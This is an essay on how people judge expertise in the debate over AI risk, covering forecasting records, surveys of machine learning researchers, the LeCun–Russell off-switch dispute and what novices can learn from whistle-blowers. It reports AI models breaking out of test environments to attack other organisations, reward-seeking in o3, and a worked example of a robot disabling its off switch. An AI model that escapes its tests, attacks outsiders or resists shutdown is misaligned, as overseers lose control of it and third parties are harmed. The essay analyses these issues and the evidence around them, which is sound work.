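Tetlock's early research found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell close to chance about five years ahead. A later study by Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

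Success at short-range forecasting is some evidence of good long-range judgement if both concern the same subject. A superforecaster's record on elections shows an ability to weigh evidence, avoid overconfidence and revise forecasts when the news changes. Those habits are useful in any subject, but a forecaster can have them without understanding how training shapes a model's aims. Forecasters also have many past elections to learn from, but no past AI takeovers.

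Waiting for the answer would hardly help either. If people survive to 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62 per cent and the AI specialists 97 per cent:

0.9962 ÷ 0.97 = 1.03

78 years of survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, and if people do not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts.

A large collection of smaller rare events would be much more informative. Suppose researchers wrote 100 questions about unlikely but serious AI incidents, each due to resolve within two years, and specialists gave each incident a 3 per cent chance while superforecasters gave each 0.38 per cent. If the incidents were independent, the chance that none happened would be about 5 per cent if the specialists were right and about 68 per cent if the superforecasters were right. Seeing no incidents would therefore favour the superforecasters by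 about 14 to 1, and seeing three or four would be strong evidence against them. Real incidents are not independent, so the researchers would need more than 100 questions, covering several generations of models. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI specialists and superforecasters, who could answer these questions. The two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand, since each would otherwise suspect the other of choosing easy ones.

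A test of grant-makers could be faster, because old proposals already exist. The organisers could take 100 applications from 2020 and 2021 whose results specialists can now assess, remove the names, and ask four groups to rank them: people who make AI safety grants, people who have spent years making grants in medicine or physics, AI researchers who have never run a funding round, and educated people with neither kind of experience. Participants would report which projects they recognised, so that the organisers could discard those answers. If the medical and physics grant-makers did clearly better than the people with no relevant experience, skill at judging experts would carry over to AI. If they did no better, and the AI grant-makers only matched the AI researchers, then what the funders know about AI safety would have come from the field itself. The organisers should include both rejected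 and successful applications, and some of the specialists who assess the results should be people these funders don't pay.

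## How machine learning and alignment researchers judge each other's work

A funder who wants an outside opinion on an alignment proposal may get a different answer from machine learning researchers than from alignment researchers. Some machine learning researchers think alignment researchers theorise about systems they have little experience of training, while some alignment researchers think machine learning researchers have never studied how a model could pass its tests and still be dangerous.

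### Two groups looking down

Downward discrimination, the ability to recognise people who know less than you do, depends on a ranking of knowledge that both parties would accept. A biology student who corrects a protester about radioactive crops can expect the protester to agree after studying biology for a few weeks. Machine learning and alignment researchers have no agreed ranking. If each group places itself above the other, each will take the other's objections for beginners' mistakes. People tend to answer such mistakes with a reading list instead of a proper reply, so the critics conclude that the other side has no reply.

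Machine learning and alignment researchers will both feel that they are judging each other correctly, since the skill they use to judge expertise doesn't help them recognise someone who knows more. A good record of predictions could show which group knows more, but Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) point out in *Expertise and public policy* that clear track records are most common where disputes are shallow.

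The two groups may also both be right about different things. Machine learning researchers usually know more about what happens when somebody trains a large model, including whether a training run was too short to show anything. Alignment researchers usually know more about the arguments over why a well-behaved model might not be safe, such as the argument that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of safety.

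Scientists also use social signals to judge each other's work. Collins and colleagues list some that gravitational-wave physicists used, including a person's earlier failures, presentation style, place in scientific networks, and even nationality and university prestige. People know roughly how reliable these signals are within their own community, but the signals can mislead them when they judge work from another. A professor may ignore an essay because its author has no university post and published it on a forum, and the essay's author may ignore the professor for not mentioning an objection that everybody on the forum knows.

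Technical connoisseurship avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require the judge to share the aims of the work. An architect can tell that bathroom tiles are straight even if they think the bathroom shouldn't have been built. A machine learning researcher who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy can still judge the experiment on OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues, for example by asking whether they checked that the later copies of the model were not just easier to influence, and whether they compared enough copies. This researcher is better placed than the architect, having trained models as well as looked at them. But this sort of connoisseurship only covers how well the work was done. Skill at running experiments doesn't settle whether a preference for pleasing the grader would matter in a much more capable model, which is a question about the premises.

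### Who knew which terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that machine learning researchers are unfamiliar with alignment. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. They rated how well they knew eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The figures below are the shares who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

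| Concept | Rough meaning | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue what people want | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser | 77% | 80% |
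| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which programs learn from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for predicting categories | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on which | 41% | 44% |

The abstract wrongly states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. According to the table, 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so the share who had heard of it must have been even higher.

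Field found gaps in knowledge on both sides. Safety researchers knew the machine learning concepts slightly less well than the other respondents did, especially hard ones such as Markov random fields. This is weak support for the complaint that alignment researchers lack the basics, because 44 per cent of the academics barely knew Markov random fields either, and many people train language models without ever needing them. Similarly, few current alignment experiments use coherent extrapolated volition, a concept from a 2004 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

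Field then asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages for six of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
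| Existing machine learning methods can produce it | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The academics and engineers were not confident that the off switch would always work, and their average answers fell just below the middle of the scale. The safety researchers were far more doubtful and rejected the claim almost unanimously. Respondents also agreed more than talk of two camps suggests, since 77 per cent of them thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and only 17 per cent thought safety work a waste of time.

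The safety researchers' averages apparently come from only seven people. Nine per cent of 111 is about ten, but every average in that column is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is nine divided by seven), so some of the ten probably skipped these questions. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the survey, so the group is too small and too similar to represent a field of more than a thousand people.

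Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and people sometimes claim to know a term they only half remember. Field could have detected some of this overclaiming by including an invented concept and counting how many respondents said they knew it.

### A term is not a language

Even accurate ratings would not measure interactional expertise. Someone who spends a minute looking up "instrumental convergence" gains what Collins and Evans call beer-mat knowledge. Someone fluent in the subject would know which versions of the argument its defenders have given up, and what would have to be true of a trained model for the remaining versions to apply.

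People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63 per cent of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence is correlational. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

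Ignorance of these terms could cause scepticism, but people's views could also affect whether they learn the terms. Somebody who already fears AI has a reason to learn them, and somebody who thinks the whole subject is silly does not. A belief that powerful AI is coming soon could lead people both to read about alignment and to worry. The safety researchers also contribute to the pattern, because they know the vocabulary from their jobs and mostly chose those jobs because they were worried. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed about the off switch, given their average. If all of them knew scalable oversight, removing them would raise the 15 per cent to about 22. That is still well below 41, but the difference is a few people.

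Field also ran an experiment that addresses causation more directly. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages changed their opinions much. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But the reading took less than five minutes, and with 87 people split across four groups, the experiment could only have detected a large effect.

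Longer exposure to the arguments seems to have had more effect. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. Gates presented the main alignment arguments and discussed the researchers' objections. Five or six months later, 51 per cent reported that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent that it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported and there was no comparison group, but they fit Collins's view that people learn things from conversation that they don't learn from reading.

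Gates's results also make ignorance look like a weaker explanation. Only 41 per cent of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, but 55 of the 97 agreed at some point in the conversation that highly intelligent systems might not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of alignment. By a rough calculation, a little over half of those new to the subject accepted the argument, compared with about six in ten of those who had heard of it.

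Many who rejected it gave reasons that alignment researchers would recognise as real objections. They expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or testers to catch faults before release. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Field used 42 of these transcripts to write the survey statements.

Opinions also varied by specialism. More than 60 per cent of the people in reinforcement learning and robotics accepted the argument, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision and language processing, though some of these groups were very small. Reisz (2007), in *Expert opinions*, quotes Collins's remark that deep expertise lies in "narrow crevasses", and machine learning has many such narrow specialisms. An alignment researcher who dismisses "machine learning people" on this subject groups together specialists who disagree with one another.

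### The coffee robot

Some of Field's respondents also wrote scathing comments. One named the belief that people can turn off misbehaving AI as the top misconception about catastrophic risk. Another objected to a forecast based on past trends, writing that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows better than to extrapolate like that.

A public argument in 2019 was more informative, because the participants had to answer each other. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had written in Scientific American that machines would not want to dominate people, because that drive comes from evolution and nobody needs to build it in. In the Facebook discussion that followed, LeCun and Russell, who by then worked mainly on alignment, each thought the other had missed something elementary. Russell argued that a robot needs only a task, not a drive to dominate. LeCun answered that nobody competent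 would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

Russell's point is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.95. If it can disable the switch for free, it can expect 1, so a robot that maximises reward will disable it. In general, with reward R, a chance p of being switched off and a penalty c for disabling the switch, it does so whenever

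p × R > c

Russell was right that this requires no instinct for survival, and LeCun was right that the result depends on what the engineers reward, since a penalty of 0.1 would be enough to make this robot leave the switch alone. But Russell had the stronger argument at the next step. The same penalty would be far too small if the task were worth 100 instead of 1, and a penalty for disabling the switch would not stop the robot from locking the door or persuading its owner to leave. Engineers would have to think of every route and set the right penalty for each.

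Neither of them could show from this example what a trained model will do. The arithmetic assumes a machine that maximises a reward somebody has written down, and Alex Turner's 2022 essay gave reasons to doubt that training produces such a machine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that a clearer account of the problem may undermine some traditional arguments for existential risk, and that some technical fixes make systems considerably less useful. That scepticism is informed. Someone who had followed the whole debate might agree or disagree that people can always turn AI off, depending on which systems they had in mind.

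### Who publishes with whom

If machine learning and alignment researchers dismiss each other's work, the effects might show up in who writes papers together. The largest relevant study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), measured a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics. It covered 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations joined people on the same side. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides.

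Parts of the evidence that Roytburg and Miller present for a deep split between safety and ethics are less dramatic than they sound. When they shuffled the labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 53 per cent of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had both safety and ethics in their work.

Their most useful figure on the relationship between alignment and machine learning, mentioned only in passing, is the 2,874 papers they classed as purely about safety. Nine of the 12 conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three published too few papers to account for that total, so mainstream reviewers evidently don't reject the whole subject. However, this "safety" category includes topics such as robustness (reliable performance under unusual or hostile conditions),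 which many people study without any interest in AI takeover.

Conference papers also leave out the work that machine learning researchers are most likely to doubt. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, acknowledges that it omits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it describes as central platforms for some communities. Citation counts would show whether each group at least reads the other, but Roytburg and Miller avoided them because they considered them noisy. A useful count would have to include the forums and separate approving citations from hostile ones.

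No one seems to have studied how machine learning and alignment researchers review each other's papers. Peng, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening Subcommunities*, argue more generally that specialist areas within AI struggle to have their work judged by their own criteria, and propose giving each area more control over reviewing. That would spare alignment researchers some unsympathetic reviewers, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice what the whole area takes for granted.

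Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that mainstream researchers usually want to show that a system does something well on average, while alignment researchers need evidence that it will not do something terrible even once. A mainstream reviewer may be impressed by a safeguard that works 99.9 per cent of the time, but an alignment reviewer will ask about the remaining failures. Field borrows a related distinction from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, between an engineering approach that starts from the faults of existing systems and a philosophical one that starts from the limits of very advanced systems.

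In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, which might have done no better. Still, the study gives some support to a machine learning researcher who complains that few outsiders check alignment results.

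### Results that both groups can check

Experiments have made the division less sharp since 2025. That February, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after extra training on insecure code, began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The team came from alignment research, but anyone who could train a model could try to repeat the result, and researchers at OpenAI soon found similar effects in other models. Nature published a version of the study in January 2026. The tests of reward-seeking on o3 followed, as did the unsuccessful attempt to repeat them on Olmo. Navaie's ten papers lacked this sort of outside check.

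Machine learning researchers can now challenge a claim about misaligned models by rerunning the experiment behind it instead of dismissing it as science fiction, and alignment researchers can no longer answer every critic by recommending an essay. It is also harder to assign researchers to one group. Field asked respondents to choose between academic, industry and safety work, but someone at OpenAI who trains models and studies reward-seeking could have fit two of those categories.

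Joint projects give each community people who can explain how the other thinks. *Trading Zones Revisited* describes how gravitational-wave physicists, who needed astronomers to point telescopes at possible sources, could send a few members to learn the astronomers' way of thinking and represent it among their fellow physicists. An engineer who has spent a year on an alignment paper can do the same for alignment research at a machine learning laboratory.

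The disagreement has mostly shifted rather than disappeared. As with Apollo Research's December 2026 framework, researchers can agree on a measurement and still disagree about what it means for more capable systems. On that question, each group can still think the other naive.

Blind cross-review would show how much the two communities' dismissal of each other's papers depends on the work and how much on who wrote it. Organisers could take 20 recent papers from each community, remove names, affiliations and vocabulary that reveals the paper's origin, and give each paper to two reviewers from each side. Reviewers would judge separately whether the experiment or proof is sound, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the conclusion matters. If connoisseurship extends to the other community's work, the two sides should mostly agree on soundness, even where they disagree about importance.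 If reviewers marked down the other community's papers only when they could see who wrote them, the dismissal would be mostly social.

The organisers would need to know how often reviewers from the same community disagree. *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS which implied that 57 per cent of accepted papers would have failed a second review, so the organisers could conclude nothing from a few split verdicts. Harsh marks are also hard to interpret. In The Scientist, Joshua Krisch describes research on peer review in which the harshest criticism often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. An alignment paper could therefore get its lowest marks from alignment researchers.

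Planted errors would avoid both problems. With the authors' permission, the organisers could alter some of the papers, for instance by removing a control group or reversing a step in a proof, and record who noticed. Suppose machine learning researchers caught flaws in alignment experiments that alignment researchers missed, while alignment researchers caught conclusions in machine learning papers that assumed a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Each group would then have reason to ask the other for a review, and a funder would know which group to consult about each kind of flaw.

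## What people without technical knowledge can judge about AI experts

A citizen who understands none of the science could not spot a missing control group in an AI paper, but can judge the researchers, and sometimes knows enough about people and institutions to do it well. The title of Collins and Weinel's paper, *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), is their name for turning a social judgement into a technical one.

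### From distrust to doubt

People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant had good reason to doubt its spokesmen's reassurances. An institution that hides bad news will say it is safe whether or not it is, so its reassurances are very little evidence of safety.

This reasoning can justify disregarding a reassurance, but it can't show that the reassurance is false. Someone who catches an AI company misdescribing a safety test has good reason to ignore the company's account of that test, but would need other evidence to conclude that its models will seize power.

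Collins and Weinel trust judgements about experts more when the person making them is closer to those experts. They have little faith in ubiquitous discrimination, the everyday ability to judge people that all adults have. For example, Richard Nixon looked shifty on television and deserved distrust over Watergate, but he looked the same when he made his historic visit to China.

Collins and Weinel allow a few exceptions. Television pictures couldn't prove that the Moon landings of 1969 were real, and American astronauts had wondered whether the Soviet Union faked the first spacewalk in 1965. But anyone could work out that the Soviet Union would have exposed a fake landing if it had known of one, and it never did. They think this silence was much stronger evidence than the television pictures.

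Collins and colleagues still exclude ubiquitous discrimination from the technical phase of a decision but sometimes admit local discrimination. The Sellafield neighbours' distrust affected how people responded to the experts' conclusions, but not the conclusions themselves. Whistle-blowers who expose faked data can change the conclusions, and so can outsiders, such as the journalists who found that tobacco companies were paying researchers. Specialists may still have to judge how much a disclosure matters.

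### Goldman's novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of them (including their credentials), their interests, and their track records.

Goldman wants the novice to find the expert who is more likely to be right, and he thinks someone must hold many true beliefs to count as an expert. Collins and Weinel want people to make the best decision they can before scientists settle the matter. They also doubt that outsiders can weigh credentials and track records when both sides are well qualified.

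A novice can't check most of an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can notice who answers objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He trusts quick, smooth delivery much less, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too. AI executives and campaigners can also hire coaches, and a chatbot can write a fluent case for either side. In the 2019 argument about the coffee robot, a reader who knew no mathematics could see that LeCun answered Russell by saying engineers would add safeguards, but would need technical knowledge to judge whether those safeguards would work.

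Consistency is only partly useful for judging experts. Voters often punish politicians for changing their minds, but a scientist who does so because of new evidence is doing the job properly. Comparing an organisation's words with its actions is more useful. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, gives an example. OpenAI's chief scientist said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", meaning AI systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which its own white paper describes as harder to monitor.

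News reports can get even an expert's credentials wrong. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher. Viewers who relied on that description would have credited him with the wrong expertise.

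### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics often say that AI companies' warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Other critics say the same of reassurances, which help companies sell products and avoid regulation.

Goldman's rule for interests is that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, the novice should trust the other more. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The rule is harder to apply to AI companies because they can benefit from both alarm and reassurance. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, despite its warnings of existential danger. The warnings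 evidently didn't frighten investors away, but they may not have attracted any either.

People without technical knowledge can consider whether a statement would suit an advertisement. "Our agents broke out of a test and attacked another company" would not, so it deserves more belief than "AI may become the most powerful technology in history." Similarly, a promise that outsiders can check is more informative than "safety is our priority," which any company can say, because the company could be caught breaking the promise.

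The strongest version of the marketing theory also fails the test that Collins and Weinel apply to the Moon landings. If the warnings were nothing but a sales pitch, rival companies, professors and disgruntled former employees would all have to keep up the pretence. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. He may have been rewarded in other ways, since Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people, but he had little to gain from sales of Anthropic's products.

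Even without a conspiracy, people whose careers depend on AI, or on fear of it, may exaggerate in good faith. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for novices to detect, because the other experts they might ask would share it.

### A thousand signatures

The day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have now signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Goldman's argument about numbers helps show how much these signatures should impress a novice.

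An expert's belief is evidence for a claim only if the expert is more likely to hold it when it is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. For two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim, the combined strength is:

[P(X believes it, if true) ÷ P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

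Suppose a novice starts at 50 per cent, and X would accept the claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent if it were false. X's belief alone raises the novice to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The effect of Y's agreement depends on how Y reached it:

| How Y decides | Y agrees with X if the claim is true | Y agrees with X if it is false | Odds after hearing both | Probability |
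|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates separately | 80% | 40% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Checks some of X's reasons | 90% | 60% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Usually repeats X | 90% | 90% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

If someone would repeat an expert's claim equally often whether it was right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence for the claim, and neither would the agreement of a thousand people like them.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if followers are good at recognising competent researchers, the size of a researcher's following is evidence of competence, even if the followers never check any results. But a novice would need to know how the followers chose whom to follow.

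Signatures on a joint statement are far from independent. A mathematician who signs a warning about AI has probably relied on colleagues who study it, and many of those colleagues learned the arguments from the same few writers. Sceptics also take arguments from one another. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun worked closely together for years, but LeCun's dissent shows that they don't just copy each other. Hinton and Bengio's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two people who never disagree with their friends.

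Counting the experts or papers on each side is safer when the result is lopsided. Weinel searched the medical literature of the 1990s and found one peer-reviewed paper arguing that the risks of AZT outweighed its benefits, and hundreds stating that its benefits outweighed its risks in pregnancy. A count on AI takeover would not be so lopsided, because surveys find that AI researchers' views on it vary widely.

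### Predictions anyone can check

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right.

A few forecasts about AI can be checked against what happened. In early 2022 Paul Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. AI did so, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least two to one. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a forecast for the following five years in which he anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip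 exports.

Well-known people on both sides have also been wrong. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists. In January 2022 LeCun said a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 language models were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

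Novices mostly hear about an expert's past predictions from people who want to promote or embarrass that expert. A fair record would include every checkable prediction each expert had made, and nobody seems to maintain one for the main participants in the debate. Such a record would mostly measure skill at predicting how fast AI improves, which is only part of what a novice wants to know about its dangers.

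### What company staff have disclosed

Insiders can supply the local knowledge that the public lacks. For example, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told OpenAI executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

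Readers don't need to know computer science to see that these emails undermine any assurance that OpenAI had its tests under control. The emails don't show what the models would do with better monitoring. Koch adds that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. So anyone estimating how often AI agents escape should treat OpenAI's own list of incidents as a minimum.

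The dispute over three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 is harder to judge. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Tomek Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the attack, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and it had not fired them for speaking out. An outsider can't tell who is right, but if the remaining staff become more guarded with evaluators, as the three researchers fear, METR's reviews will be weaker evidence that a company is safe.

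Coxon's resignation did less to weaken any particular technical claim. He mostly accused the companies of going too fast, which is partly a judgement about acceptable risk. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) covers Coxon's later testimony to New York City Council that the companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody gave them. That is a technical claim, so its weight depends on his expertise and evidence, and having seen the companies from inside is not enough to support it.

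The public can learn less from employees' silence when the law does not protect those who speak. The Soviet Union was free to challenge the Moon landings, so its silence was informative, but AI company staff are often not free to speak. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, which backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistle-blower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers he and his colleagues feared were not illegal.

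California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify, and the protection does not cover posts on social media. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The US Congress was still considering its own proposals in August 2026. Until staff can speak safely, a lack of complaints from inside a company is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

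### Whom the public trusts

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and found that about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest. Confidence in the US military was about as high, and Facebook ranked last among the organisations listed. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 59 per cent of American adults and 55 per cent of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These polls measured whom people trust to handle AI, not whom they believe about its dangers. Someone who distrusts Anthropic to build AI safely might still believe its warnings.

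Quoting one expert from each side can make it harder for people to judge how much experts agree. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less difference between the issues on which the economists mostly agreed and those on which they were split than people who saw only the numbers. News stories that quote one AI optimist and one pessimist could have the same effect.

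*Defending Expertise*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Collins's work, quotes his warning against becoming too sceptical on discovering that scientists argue, because arguing is a normal part of science. Some people take any disagreement as a sign that nobody knows anything.

An experiment could test which kinds of information help novices judge experts. Researchers could collect pairs of opposing forecasts that AI specialists made in 2021 about questions since resolved, and ask people who don't know the outcomes which specialist they would have believed. One group would see videos of the two specialists, another would learn who paid them, and a third would see their earlier predictions. If the videos made people more confident but no more accurate, evidence from debates about AI would also support Collins and Weinel's view that demeanour is a poor guide to whom to believe.

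### Five experts on one page

By January 2026, Snoswell, Shafiabady and three other researchers in Australia had said on the website The Conversation whether they thought AI posed an existential threat.

| Expert | Post | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niusha Shafiabady | Associate professor in computational intelligence | Yes | More capable AI makes misuse easier and weakens human control |
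| Seyedali Mirjalili | Professor of artificial intelligence | Yes | People may use AI for war and mass surveillance |
| Aaron Snoswell | Senior research fellow in AI accountability | No | Today's AI is brittle pattern-matching, and the risks come from human choices |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley | Research scientist in responsible innovation | No | Any threat comes from people |
| Simon Coghlan | Senior lecturer in digital ethics | No | AI's understanding is seriously limited |

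Thomas and Buckmaster advise non-experts to combine several ways of judging experts, since each has problems. Three of the five experts said AI isn't an existential threat and two said it is. That split is too close to settle the question, especially as an editor may have chosen the five to show a range of views. Judging by job title favours the opposite answer, because the two who said yes are the only ones with posts in technical AI. But a job title doesn't show whether someone has trained a large language model or studied how people might lose control of one.

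The five experts' interests give little reason to trust one over another. All of them work for universities or a government research agency, and none has an obvious commercial stake in the answer. A specialist in accountability might be inclined to think accountability is the main problem, but that is a weak reason to discount their view.

The five experts don't respond to one another, so the reader can't see who would answer objections best. Their agreement also isn't fully independent. Snoswell calls current systems "stochastic parrots", a phrase from the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, and Coghlan makes a similar point about predicting patterns. Shafiabady relies on surveys and on a statement that hundreds of other people signed.

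Reading closely helps more than any of this. Mirjalili worries more about people using AI to destroy civilisation than about AI doing it alone, and Bentley thinks any threat would come from humans. A reader without technical knowledge can notice that they largely agree on where the danger lies, and that they gave opposite answers because they understood the question differently.

The reader can also check some claims against later events. Snoswell called AI's recent gains "incremental and unsustainable", and Coghlan wrote that language models lack a reliable capacity for logical understanding. AI's advances in mathematics during 2026 are strong evidence against both claims, so their case that AI is too limited to be dangerous is now much weaker, though the advances don't affect Snoswell's point about human choices.

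None of this gives the reader a probability of an AI takeover. But a voter may not need one, because Shafiabady, Mirjalili and Snoswell all want stronger oversight of AI even though they disagree about whether it threatens human existence.

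## Who should tell the public how far experts agree

Five researchers on a web page can't show how opinion is split in the rest of their profession, and few readers have time to find out. Readers usually hear about it from somebody with an interest in the answer, such as a minister, a company or a campaign group. Collins and Evans think that a democracy should have an independent committee to tell the public how far experts agree, and that politicians should follow a rule about what they say once the committee has reported.

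### Overruling experts honestly

The rule belongs to elective modernism, which Collins and Evans set out in *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017). They want a democracy to uphold the values of science for their own sake, whether or not scientists turn out to be right. In *Populism and Science* (2019), they argue that some ways of making claims are better than others. It is better to look for ways a claim could be false, to ignore who made it, to keep self-interest out of it and to be honest. Experts who work like this also make it harder for a government to do whatever it wants, much as independent courts and a free press do.

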